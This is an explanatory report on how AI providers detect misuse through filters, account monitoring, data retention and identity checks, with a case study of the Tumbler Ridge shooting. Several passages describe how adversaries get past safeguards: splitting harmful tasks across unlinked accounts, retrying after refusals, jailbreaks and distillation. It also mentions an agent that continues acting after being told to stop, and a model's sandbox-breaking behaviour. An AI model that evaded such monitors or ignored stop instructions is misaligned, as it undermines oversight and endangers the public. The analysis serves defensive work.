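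The rarity of attackers explains some of this caution. Suppose a service has 100 million users, 10 of whom will carry out an attack within a year, and its monitor flags 10,000 users for violent scenarios, including all 10. Only one in 1,000 flagged users is then a future attacker. Reporting every flagged user to the police would mean reporting 9,990 other people, including novelists and troubled teenagers. Reporting only users who show signs of an imminent plan would spare most of these people, but it would miss an attacker who never described a plan.

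The police can have evidence that the company lacks. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s ban of Canada school shooter’s account raises scrutiny* reports that police knew of the shooter's history of mental health problems and had once removed guns from the home, though the guns were later returned. If such a history were 50 times as common among future attackers as among other flagged users, it would raise the probability that a flagged user is a future attacker from 0.1% to about 5%, which could justify a careful inquiry but not an arrest. But the police can combine their records with the company's flags only if the company gives them names, and most of the people named would pose no threat.

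Experts disagreed about whether that trade-off is acceptable. The Straits Times quotes Tracy Vaillancourt, who studies youth violence at the University of Ottawa, calling the decision a missed opportunity, though she recognised that protecting privacy is difficult. Cynthia Khoo, a human rights lawyer, warned against turning AI companies into a private surveillance arm of the police. One case cannot settle the question, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar accounts the company chose not to report and how many of those users went on to harm anyone.

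What has changed since then is disputed. Canada's AI minister summoned OpenAI officials to explain their safety procedures soon after the company disclosed the ban. In September 2026, British Columbia sued the company in California for failing to warn the police. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that the province alleges OpenAI never delivered the safety reforms it promised, despite public apologies from its chief executive, Sam Altman.

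Later reporting has also raised doubts about the answers ChatGPT gave. After journalists published some of the shooter's conversations, the Canadian government said they raised serious questions about OpenAI (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*). Joveski (2026), in *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*, describes an allegation that the chatbot advised the shooter about weapons in the months before the attack. If that is true, the safeguards on individual answers also failed, not just the decision about the police. If any of those conversations took place after June 2025, the ban did not keep the shooter off the service.

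## What can monitoring not see, and what must it know about users?

Monitoring depends on linkage, the ability to tell that several requests or accounts belong to the same person or group. Without it, a provider may have logged every piece of a harmful task and still not know that one person received them all. Providers can improve linkage by keeping records longer and checking who their users are, but both reduce honest users' privacy.

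### What a defence can achieve without linkage

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* proves a limit on defences against split-request misuse when the provider cannot connect the accounts involved. The limit holds even if the provider can see all requests from all users, has unlimited computing power and knows exactly what each answer enables someone to do. The provider lacks only information about who will combine the answers outside the service.

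Suppose a phishing scheme needs a password form, an email template and hosting instructions. In the same week, 20 honest users ask for such a form, 50 for such a template and 200 for such instructions, all from new accounts. Nothing distinguishes the fraudster's requests from theirs. The service can stop the scheme by withholding any one piece, so the cheapest way is to refuse everybody who asks for a password form, which wrongs 20 people. If it does this only half the time, at random, it stops half of such schemes and wrongs 10 people on average. In general, let *D* be the number of honest requests for the least requested piece, and *B* the average number of honest requests the service is willing to refuse. If adversaries get one attempt, the lowest success rate the service can hold them to is

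1 − *B*/*D*

A service that refused no more than 1% of the 270 honest requests on average would stop only 13.5% of schemes. A better classifier would not help, because any score it computed from the requests would be the same whether one person or three received the answers.

The limit is much looser if honest requests come from recognisable sources. If one web agency makes all 20 requests for password forms, the service can refuse the first such request from any unfamiliar account and let the agency's later ones through. Stopping the scheme then requires one wrongful refusal instead of 20. How well a service can balance security against wrongful refusals therefore depends on how honest requests for the same things are distributed among users.

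Retries remove this advantage. An adversary can learn from a refusal what fails, but the provider cannot tell from it whether the blocked user was an adversary or a customer. In the most favourable grouping, the share of harmful tasks that succeeded rose from zero with one attempt to 37% with two and 92% with sixteen.

The experiments used 91 harmful programming tasks and 11,393 honest requests for the same functionality. The researchers allowed each defence to refuse at most 1% of these matched requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. They tested ten policies, including one with no defence, and none gave adequate protection within those limits. The table shows some of the results when adversaries had one attempt. Its last row is a theoretical comparison, not one of the ten policies.

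| Policy | Harmful tasks that succeeded | Matched honest requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that judges each request with a summary of earlier ones | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% |
| Exact record of what each linked group has obtained | 100% | 0% |
| Exact record of what all users together have obtained | 0% | 22.3% |
| Monitor that knows who receives every answer | 0% | 0% |

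The exact records are always correct about what an answer provides, so their failures are due to linkage alone. Keeping a separate record for each group misses every task because no group holds all the pieces. Keeping a single record for everyone stops every task, but it treats unrelated users as if they were working together. TwinGate, which caught most harmful tasks in its own test, blocked nothing at the setting in the table. Other settings that met only the limit on matched requests blocked 43% to 63% of unrelated traffic.

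A refusal rate of 22.3% may be more tolerable than it sounds, because it applies only to people who ask for the same things as adversaries. If one in 1,000 honest requests were of this kind, the service would refuse about 0.02% of honest requests, which a provider might accept to prevent a grave harm. But it would repeatedly refuse the same programmers and researchers.

The percentages do not estimate how much real misuse escapes detection, because the tasks were synthetic and public data do not show which real accounts belong together or how often people combine answers elsewhere. Real adversaries can also be careless. In Anthropic's distillation cases, shared payment methods and synchronised traffic helped connect the accounts.

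*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* describes remedies that rely on more than the requests themselves. A provider can seek independent evidence of who is behind an account, from payment details, reputation or a verified identity. It can limit requests and make new accounts harder to open, so that each further attempt takes more money or effort. It can also restrict what people do with the answers, such as by running generated code only in an isolated environment. All of these measures also make the service harder for honest people to use.

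### Gaps that linkage does not close

Perfect linkage does not help when a single answer completes the harm, because a later review cannot undo it. It also does not help with new accounts, because without a history a stateful monitor has no more information than a static guardrail. A provider could restrict new accounts until they have built up a history, but that would inconvenience every honest new user and make established accounts more attractive to thieves.

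Monitors that look for unusual activity can fail when ordinary activity changes. Suppose accounts send an average of 20 requests a day, with a standard deviation of 10, and the monitor flags any account that sends more than 60. If daily requests follow a normal distribution, it flags about 3 accounts in 100,000 each day. A popular new feature then raises the average to 50. If the standard deviation stays at 10, the monitor now flags about 16% of accounts. Raising the limit to 90 restores the old flag rate, but the monitor then misses an account that sends 70 spam requests a day, which the old limit would have caught.

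AI agents make normal use even harder to define. An agent may work all night, retry a failed request with small changes and produce hundreds of outputs in one format, any of which would be suspicious in an account run by a person. It is also less clear who is responsible for an agent's actions. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that continues to act after being told to stop. If a monitoring system counted those actions against the account, it would hold the user responsible for the model's fault.

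A provider's records also cover only its own service. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio might miss misuse spread across several companies' models. When another business resells a model or builds a product on it, thousands of people may share one account. An honest customer's requests can then complete the pattern that an adversary's requests began, and banning the account would punish everyone who uses it.

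Open-weight models leave the largest gap in monitoring. Their developers publish the parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the models without sending the developers any records. As Clifford points out, developers then have no reliable way to oversee how people modify or use the models. They have to act before release, for example by removing dangerous material from the training data. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an industry body for developers of advanced AI, warns that removing this material has limits, because much of the same knowledge is essential for legitimate science. Users can also supply the missing information themselves.

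### How long do providers keep records?

Providers create another gap in monitoring when they promise business customers not to keep their data. The Frontier Model Forum describes logs as a cheap and valuable way to find patterns that real-time detection missed and to learn where classifiers fail. Without logs, a provider that discovers a new kind of misuse cannot search earlier traffic for it.

Anthropic tried to close this gap in June 2026 by requiring 30 days of data retention for its most capable models. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models on those terms, and that Microsoft restricted their use among its own staff. Anthropic dropped the requirement less than three months later. Part of the difficulty was administrative. Anthropic explains that a business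 must notify all its customers and update its contracts when it adds a vendor trusted with its data.

The requirement is still the default. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models it applies to, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. The requirement also covers the versions that Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer on their clouds. The table compares the requirement with other current arrangements.

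| Arrangement | What the provider or customer keeps | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API, by default | Prompts and answers, usually for up to 30 days | Automated systems and OpenAI's reviewers |
| OpenAI, zero data retention | No prompts or answers, apart from images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material | OpenAI's reviewers, for those images only |
| OpenAI, zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | Prompts and answers, in storage the customer controls | Automated systems and the customer |
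| OpenAI, Private Retention | Encrypted prompts and answers, on OpenAI's servers | Automated systems, and staff only if the law requires it |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | Prompts and answers that classifiers flag | OpenAI's reviewers |
| Anthropic's most capable models, by default | Prompts and answers, for at least 30 days | Automated systems by default |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Prompts and answers, in the customer's cloud account if it chooses | Automated systems and the customer's staff |

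OpenAI and Anthropic both place conditions on zero data retention. OpenAI must approve each customer and may withdraw the arrangement for particular models after written notice. The customer then moves to Private Retention or, if OpenAI considers it necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, to Safety Retention. Anthropic offers zero retention, which it may change or withdraw, to eligible businesses for their internal applications until they can move to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Its real-time classifiers still check these customers' traffic.

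The newer systems differ in who learns of a flag. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards sends flags to the customer, even if the customer is the adversary. Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI also learns each flag's category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act. But OpenAI's staff cannot read the content to check whether a flag is correct, so a law firm flagged by mistake might have to show OpenAI its client's confidential documents to clear itself.

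Thirty days is also short compared with much of the misuse that providers have reported. The copying that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba lasted from May to July 2026, so no single 30-day record would have covered all of it. Keeping records for longer would reveal more slow misuse, but it would also prolong the risk to every honest customer's data.

One compromise is to keep a classifier's scores for longer than the chats it scored. When Anthropic's systems flag a consumer's chat as a violation, Anthropic may keep the chat for up to two years and the scores for up to seven. A score reveals much less about a person than a chat does. But it may outlast the chat by five years, during which nobody can reread the chat to check whether the classifier was right.

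### Identity checks

Verifying identities makes it harder for one person to pose as many users. If each of the 5,380 accounts in the Moonshot case had needed a different person's passport, the operator would have had to obtain thousands of them. But people can borrow, buy or steal identities, so a check doesn't prove who is using an account.

Anthropic began introducing identity checks in 2026. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reports that some users feared the company would store their data and use it for other purposes. Anthropic says in *Identity verification on Claude* that it asks for the minimum it needs and shares the data only with Persona, which carries out the checks, unless a valid legal process requires otherwise. Persona holds the identity document and the selfie, while Anthropic decides how Persona may use them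 and how long it keeps them.

This separation means fewer places hold both a user's passport and their conversations, but it does not make the conversations anonymous, because Anthropic controls both sets of data. The checks also exclude some honest people. Anthropic does not accept student cards, digital driving licences or temporary paper documents, so someone waiting for a replacement licence may be unable to pass.

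Checks can reveal much less than this. According to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, Anthropic checks ages through a company called Yoti, which deletes the selfie or document as soon as it has checked the user's age and sends Anthropic only a pass or a fail. This is enough to keep children off a service, but it doesn't help link accounts held by the same person, because one adult could pass the check for 50 accounts.

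To link a person's accounts without learning their name, a provider would need a code that stays the same each time that person signs up. An independent issuer could check each person's passport and give them one random code per service. The provider could then count accounts per code, and the use of different codes for each service would prevent companies from combining their records. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* lists privacy-preserving credentials as a possible remedy but does not test them. Such credentials would not stop people from lending or selling their codes.

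### Verified access for professionals

Identity checks can also give honest specialists more freedom. The Frontier Model Forum describes programmes in which a developer verifies a user and then relaxes some safeguards. A vaccine researcher, for example, might receive a model with fewer restrictions on discussing pathogens.

Verification helps by lowering the share of users who mean harm. Suppose 10,000 anonymous people ask a sensitive question about a virus, and ten of them mean harm. To stop those ten, the provider must also refuse the 9,990 honest people. If only one verified researcher in 100,000 means harm, the provider could answer 10,000 of them with about a 10% chance that any of them meant harm. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on what the answer would enable someone to do.

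Anthropic uses verified access for its Mythos models. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that Claude Mythos 5.1 was available only to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. Anthropic applies the same restriction to Mythos 5.2, which it introduced in November. OpenAI has used identity verification more narrowly, to let some users regain access to a coding model after being flagged.

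A verified account is more valuable to a thief because it has fewer restrictions. The Frontier Model Forum therefore suggests that developers combine access controls with monitoring and require verified users to follow good security practices. A professional may then get fewer refusals but be monitored more closely. Verification programmes also favour people whom an institution can vouch for. A university laboratory can show what it works on much more easily than an independent security researcher or a student, whose questions may be just as legitimate.

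### How well does Clio protect privacy?

Clio, Anthropic's system for grouping conversations, was designed to reveal patterns of use without revealing anything about individuals. Tamkin and colleagues define private information broadly, so that it includes details that could identify a business with 15 employees. Clio has four layers of protection:

1. The model that summarises each conversation has instructions to leave out private information.
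2. Clio discards any cluster that contains too few conversations or too few accounts.
3. The model that writes a summary of each cluster has the same instructions to omit private information.
4. Another model reads the cluster summaries and removes any cluster that still contains some.

Anthropic tested these layers on 5,000 conversations. About 10% of the original conversations contained private information, compared with about 1.5% of the individual summaries. None of the cluster summaries that analysts can read contained any. A language model judged whether each text contained private information, and it had classified 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly.

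The result is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than finding none in 5,000, because the 5,000 conversations were grouped into far fewer clusters. If each cluster held about 100 conversations, as Anthropic assumes when estimating Clio's costs, the test would have produced about 50 clusters. Finding no private information in 50 clusters is consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%. The layers may also miss the same private information, since similar models do the summarising and the checking.

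Clio offers no mathematical guarantee of privacy, such as differential privacy or *k*-anonymity. Differential privacy ensures that adding or removing one person's data barely changes the published result, while *k*-anonymity ensures that each person's record looks the same as those of at least *k* − 1 others. Tamkin and colleagues explain that both are hard to apply to free text. They also warn that a summary may reveal something sensitive about a community without identifying any of its members.

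The main limit is that safety investigations omit two of these layers, the minimum cluster size and the final check for private information. This is hard to avoid, because a rule that hides small groups would also hide a lone adversary or a small network. Users' privacy then depends on Anthropic restricting which employees can see the results. Anthropic also excludes certain accounts from Clio, including those of trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements. This protects those customers, but it means Clio cannot detect any misuse among them.

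### The privacy objection

People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and failing marriages, and a monitor that processes months of these conversations can reveal far more about a user than a filter that checks one. Critics object to monitoring partly because they consider this intrusive even if nothing goes wrong. Tamkin and colleagues accept that some users may see a system like Clio as invasive and trust AI assistants less because of it.

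Monitoring may also discourage people from speaking freely. Someone who has read about a company reporting a user to the police may decide not to ask about intrusive violent thoughts, even though an answer could have led them to seek help. This effect is hard to measure because unasked questions leave no record. It is probably stronger for honest users than for determined adversaries, who can move to an open-weight model.

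Stored conversations can also be demanded by courts or stolen. OpenAI and Anthropic both keep data beyond their 30-day limits when the law requires it, so a court order can delay deletion. Anthropic promises to notify customers of a breach under the terms of their contracts, but this does not undo the loss of privacy.

Providers reply that software does most of the reading, that few employees can open a conversation, and that serious misuse is sometimes visible only across many exchanges. Clifford notes that a system can report general patterns of misuse without staff having to examine individuals' data. Anthropic adds that it has never trained its models on business customers' data without explicit permission. It also consulted civil society groups while developing Clio, and some of them asked about government access to the data.

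These replies address the worry that a curious employee will read conversations better than the worry that a court or a thief will obtain them, because a stored conversation is just as exposed to courts and thieves whether a person or a program reads it. Encryption with keys that only the customer holds gives stronger protection. OpenAI says its staff have no copy of those keys, so a thief who copied the stored files from OpenAI could not read them. A court could still order the customer to hand over its records, and a thief could attack the customer instead.

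So far, this protection is mainly for businesses. OpenAI offers zero data retention to eligible API customers, and Anthropic designed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards for companies. Individual users, whose conversations are often the most intimate, have to rely on the provider's internal rules.

### Which data-protection rules apply?

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people. It does not prohibit monitoring, but a company needs a legal basis for processing the data. To detect misuse, a company can rely on its legitimate interests, which it must weigh against its users' rights. It must collect no more data than the purpose requires and keep it no longer than necessary. Stricter conditions apply to information about health, sex life, religion and political opinions, all of which come up in ordinary chats.

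Willing reports that regulated firms could not adopt Anthropic's models because storing proprietary data breached GDPR requirements, but this is too simple. GDPR has no general ban on keeping data for 30 days, and it protects personal information rather than trade secrets. A bank's difficulty more likely comes from its customers' personal data together with its contracts and duties of confidentiality.

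The GDPR still applies if the records are moved to the customer's own cloud, because a program that searches personal data is processing it wherever it is stored. The move does give the customer more control over who has access. Willing advises buyers to ask what "zero retention" does not cover, since a provider may discard prompts and answers but keep technical data and safety signals, and to ask which countries' authorities can access the servers.

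US law can permit retention of even very sensitive data, such as medical records. OpenAI allows healthcare customers with the appropriate contract to process patients' information under both Private Retention and Safety Retention. US law also requires providers, including OpenAI, to report apparent child sexual abuse material they find, which is why OpenAI keeps flagged images for review even under zero data retention.

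The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Closing an account that someone needs for work might qualify, and that person could then be entitled to have a human reconsider the decision. This can conflict with the promise that no employee will read a customer's conversations, because a user appealing a wrongful ban may have to let the reviewer read them.

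## Which method suits which misuse, and how are they combined?

The best safeguard against a harm depends mostly on how many exchanges the harm requires. A filter can stop the first harmful answer, while a monitor can detect a pattern only after several requests.

| Harm | Exchanges it usually takes | Safeguard that can act in time |
|---|---|---|
| One dangerous answer | One, or dozens for a complex weapon | Filter |
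| Fraud or hacking campaign | Dozens to thousands | Monitoring, with filters for the most dangerous steps |
| Spam | Thousands | Monitoring and limits on volume |
| Abusive images | One | Filter |
| Copying a model | Hundreds of thousands or more | Monitoring, and limits on what each answer reveals |

### One dangerous answer

When one answer is enough to do the harm, only a filter or the model's own refusal can act in time.

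Building most weapons would take more than one answer from a model, though. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report assumes that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a biological weapon. The company therefore worries most about universal jailbreaks that work throughout such a project without making the answers worse. It had predicted that publicly known jailbreaks of this kind would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten.

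If jailbreaks were available on one day in ten, at random, a project that needed help on 20 separate days would take about 200 days on average to get it, while someone who needed only one session would wait about ten. A filter with occasional gaps therefore protects much better against slow projects than quick ones. Anthropic admits that it cannot be confident a single session would give little help. By February it knew of no such jailbreak that had been public in the previous six months, but those that testers found privately took longer to fix than it had hoped.

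Monitoring has more time to detect misuse that unfolds slowly. But Anthropic warns that sophisticated groups can make dangerous biology look like ordinary research, and a year of such requests may resemble a year of requests from a legitimate laboratory. In that case, checking who the user is may help more than analysing the requests further.

### A long fraud or hacking campaign

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives state-sponsored espionage and data extortion as examples of misuse that classifiers can detect only by examining many requests together. Monitoring can stop a campaign that lasts for weeks, but some intrusions take only hours. The monitor therefore also has to run while the account is active, and the service has to be able to respond before an investigation ends.

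One such response is to remove a single feature. Before Anthropic released a tool that let Claude operate a computer, it concluded that the tool could help people generate and distribute spam, so it added the option to disable the tool for accounts that showed signs of misuse. An honest customer flagged by mistake would lose that tool but keep the rest of the service.

Filters can help if a campaign includes a step that few honest customers need. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that the model may search source code for vulnerabilities but not write exploits, the programs that use a vulnerability to break in, and that the service sends requests for exploits to a weaker model. Most people who defend software need to find vulnerabilities, but far fewer need working exploits, and those who do can apply for verified access.

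### Mass production of spam or abusive images

The harm from spam grows with its volume, so a late response can still prevent most of it. Suppose a fraudster wants 100,000 scam emails and requests 1,000 an hour. A filter with 90% recall lets 10,000 through. A monitor that suspends the account after two hours lets only 2,000 through, even if it never flags any email as a scam. Spreading the requests over 100 unlinked accounts would remove most of this advantage.

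Abusive images are different because even one does serious harm. Software finds known images of child sexual abuse by computing a short code, called a hash, from each uploaded image and comparing it with the hashes of images that investigators have catalogued. Anthropic does this on its products. The check needs no user history, but it can't recognise uncatalogued images, so a service that generates images also needs a classifier to check each new image before the user receives it. The account's history can still show afterwards whether the request was part of a larger operation.

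### Copying a model through its outputs

A competitor who copies a model needs a huge number of answers. Nearly all of them are harmless individually, but their volume gives monitoring plenty of evidence. According to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*, Claude Fable 5 launched with a classifier for large-scale copying attempts.

A provider can also make each answer less useful as training data. People had been extracting Claude's reasoning by editing earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the record of the model's thinking. Anthropic blocked this for new API accounts in September 2026 and has since blocked it for all API accounts. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the techniques used in Fable 5.2 reduced the amount of data copiers collected by 90% to 99%.

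That is a large reduction, but the same reduction in the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba would still leave the equivalent of 1.5 to 15 million. This approach's main advantage is that it works even if the provider cannot link the accounts. It also causes honest customers little trouble, although a few must change software that relied on editing conversations.

### A layered system, step by step

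Most services face all of these harms, so they combine methods. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day from a million accounts, and 50 of those accounts produce a total of 1,000 harmful exchanges.

1. A cheap filter scores every exchange. It flags 900 of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones, or about 500,000.
2. A costlier model reads only the flagged exchanges. It confirms 810 of the harmful ones and wrongly confirms 5,000 harmless ones. The service blocks these 5,810 exchanges or sends them to a weaker model.
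3. Monitoring software later reviews account histories, including exchanges that the filter did not flag. It picks out 35 of the 50 harmful accounts and 400 honest ones.
4. Investigators examine these 435 accounts. At 20 minutes each, this takes 145 hours, or a day's work for about 18 people. They confirm misuse in 30 accounts.
5. The provider retrains the filter on what the investigators found. The first two checks had let 190 harmful exchanges through. If these were spread evenly over the 50 accounts, 114 came from the 30 confirmed ones and can serve as new examples.

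The provider can also retrain the filter on harmless exchanges that it wrongly blocked. iTnews reports that Anthropic cited detecting new attacks and reducing false positives as reasons for keeping data for 30 days. Feedback can work well against a known attack. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier Anthropic added after the Amazon report blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. But in the example, the provider still doesn't know about the other 76 harmful exchanges. Retraining may therefore improve the filter most against the kinds of misuse that the provider already finds.

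The service blocks an exchange only if both of the first two checks flag it, which lowers recall to 90% × 90% = 81% and the false positive rate to 5% × 1% = 0.05%. The review of account histories raises both, because it finds some of the misuse that the filters missed but adds false alarms of its own. If the provider reviewed only accounts that the filter had flagged, it would lose much of the gain in recall, because an adversary who never triggered the filter would never be reviewed.

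### Why shared blind spots matter

Suppose a service has three layers that examine everything, and each misses 10% of misuse. If their errors were independent, all three would miss the same case only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. In practice, some misuse is likely to defeat every layer. Let *c* be the share of misuse that no layer recognises, and *m*₁, *m*₂ and *m*₃ the three miss rates on the rest. If errors on the rest are independent, the share of misuse that gets past all three is

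*c* + (1 − *c*) × *m*₁ × *m*₂ × *m*₃

If *c* is 5%, each layer still has an overall miss rate of 10% when it misses about 5.3% of the rest. Tests of the individual layers would give the same results as before, but the system would now miss about 5% of misuse, 50 times the figure from simple multiplication. A fourth layer with the same blind spot would make almost no difference. Adversaries look for blind spots, so *c* will probably rise once they find one.

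Layered safeguards are more likely to share blind spots if they use the same training examples, the same written policy or versions of the same model. The Frontier Model Forum describes testing safeguards together as well as separately, because some weaknesses appear only when safeguards are combined.

Layers can also fail together simply because one setting switches them both off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a fault that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed in August. On the platforms where contractors test and rate Claude's answers, a setting meant only for internal use switched off both the biological-weapons filters and the logging that fed later reviews. About 50,000 people produced some 133 million exchanges under this setting over eleven months. Multiplying the two layers' miss rates would have been worthless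 for this traffic, because neither layer was working.

Anthropic still had the raw transcripts and could examine them later. It used Claude Sonnet 5 to read every message from a person, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and a sample of 30 from the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring, though Sonnet 5 may miss the same misuse as filters built from other Claude models. Anthropic concluded that other faults of this kind were more likely than it had thought.

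Layers can also strengthen each other. For example, a monitor can limit how many times an attacker retries against a filter. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that skilled attackers in tests got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to work, suspending the account after three attempts would reduce their chance of success to about 19%.

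### What providers do now

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 review by Isabella Duan, Zaheed Kara and colleagues, covers the use of AI by non-state groups for weapons and cyberattacks. It identifies five practices: filtering the training data, training the model further to behave safely, evaluating it before release, and monitoring its use and controlling access after release. Static filters and monitoring are therefore only part of the defence, and developers need less of both if the model never learned the dangerous material.

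Anthropic has changed how much it relies on each layer. Its safeguards report of May 2025 listed offline monitoring, which analyses exchanges after the fact, alongside real-time classifiers, access controls, rewards for reporting weaknesses, threat intelligence and rapid response. By February 2026, Anthropic was placing less emphasis on offline monitoring for known biological and chemical weapons. In June 2026, it introduced the 30-day retention requirement for its most capable models. It makes sense to rely more on filters for weapons and more on stored records for campaigns, because the two kinds of harm leave different amounts of time to respond.

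The filters on these models have also become less intrusive. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported in June that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. With Fable 5.1, cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, fell by about 60%. Help Net Security reports that cybersecurity blocks fell by roughly another 60% with Fable 5.2, and biology blocks by about 40%.

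Compounding the two cybersecurity reductions would leave about 16% of the original interventions, but the second figure covers more products than the first, and part of the first reduction came from allowing searches for vulnerabilities. Fewer blocks are an improvement only if the filters still catch the requests they should block, and Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as its predecessor's. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 acknowledges that its classifiers still block some harmless requests, because the company chose a wider safety margin for a model with stronger hacking abilities.

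Evidence from real misuse is limited. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) states that all but one of its misuse cases from December 2025 to August 2026 involved models other than Fable and the Mythos class. This could mean the stricter safeguards worked, but Fable was on general release for only part of that period.

OpenAI and Google also layer their checks. OpenAI runs small classifiers before its Safety Reasoner, and Google uses probes in Gemini. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* reports that OpenAI introduced customer-controlled storage in August 2026, a month before Anthropic announced its own version. Google offers ShieldGemma, a family of guard models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, for developers who want to run their own filters.

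### The provider and the company building on its model

A provider sees traffic from many customers. A company that builds a product on the provider's model sees only its own application, but it knows much better what normal use looks like there.

Suppose a bank runs a customer-service assistant, and a thief steals the bank's API key to write hacking tools. Perhaps one in 10,000 of the bank's honest conversations includes a request for code, compared with one in five across all the provider's traffic. If the thief always asks for code, one such request multiplies the odds of theft by 10,000 when judged against the bank's normal use, but only by 5 when judged against the provider's overall traffic. The bank could also block requests for code, since its customers rarely need any, but a general provider that did the same would lose the customers who use it for programming.

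The provider could build a separate profile of normal use for each customer, but the bank would still know things the provider doesn't, such as a planned product launch or an employee's current project. Anthropic reports that large companies have long monitored their own staff for insider threats and now want help monitoring AI agents. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards use the customer's knowledge by sending the flags to the customer.

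The provider has the advantage if an adversary uses several applications. A fraudster who divides a task among five companies' chatbots shows each company only one part. The provider handles all five parts, though it can connect them only if the companies pass on information about their users. The provider can also learn from an attack on one customer and update the filter for all its customers.

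Dividing the work can leave gaps if each side assumes that the other is watching. The same model may also be protected differently on different platforms. To check for this, Anthropic regularly sends the same test prompts to its own service and to the versions on Amazon's and Google's clouds, and confirms that the filters block the same content on each.

### What do official rules require?

Binding rules generally require companies to manage risks and report serious incidents, without specifying how to detect misuse. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents to the authorities. A voluntary code of practice, which helps providers show that they comply, includes both filtering inputs and outputs and monitoring after release. California's SB 53, in effect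 since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents.

Neither law favours filters or behaviour-based monitoring outright. But the duty to report incidents gives companies some reason to keep and review records, within the limits of data-protection law, because filters miss some misuse and companies can't report what they haven't noticed.

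The AI Act also requires watermarking, a safeguard separate from filters and monitors. Anthropic explains that it must add an invisible watermark to text from models released after 2 August 2026 and offer a way to detect it. Regulators, journalists and fact-checkers can apply to use the detector, which could help them recognise a network of machine-written news sites after publication. The watermark contains no information about the user, so it cannot show which accounts produced the text.

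Official guidance mostly recommends combining methods. The *International AI Safety Report* concludes that safeguards during training, at deployment and in later monitoring give stronger protection when combined. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which came out of an international meeting in May 2026, sets research priorities rather than duties for companies. It takes account of the spread of AI agents and the growth of misuse.

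UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, focuses on whether the safeguards reduce risk enough. With several collaborators, it has published an example of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. The example links tests of safeguards to the decision to release a model. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's recommendations for the industry take a similar approach. Under these, a developer may restrict what the model does, detect and act on violations quickly, or both, but must make a strong case that adversaries would find it hard to get around these measures reliably.
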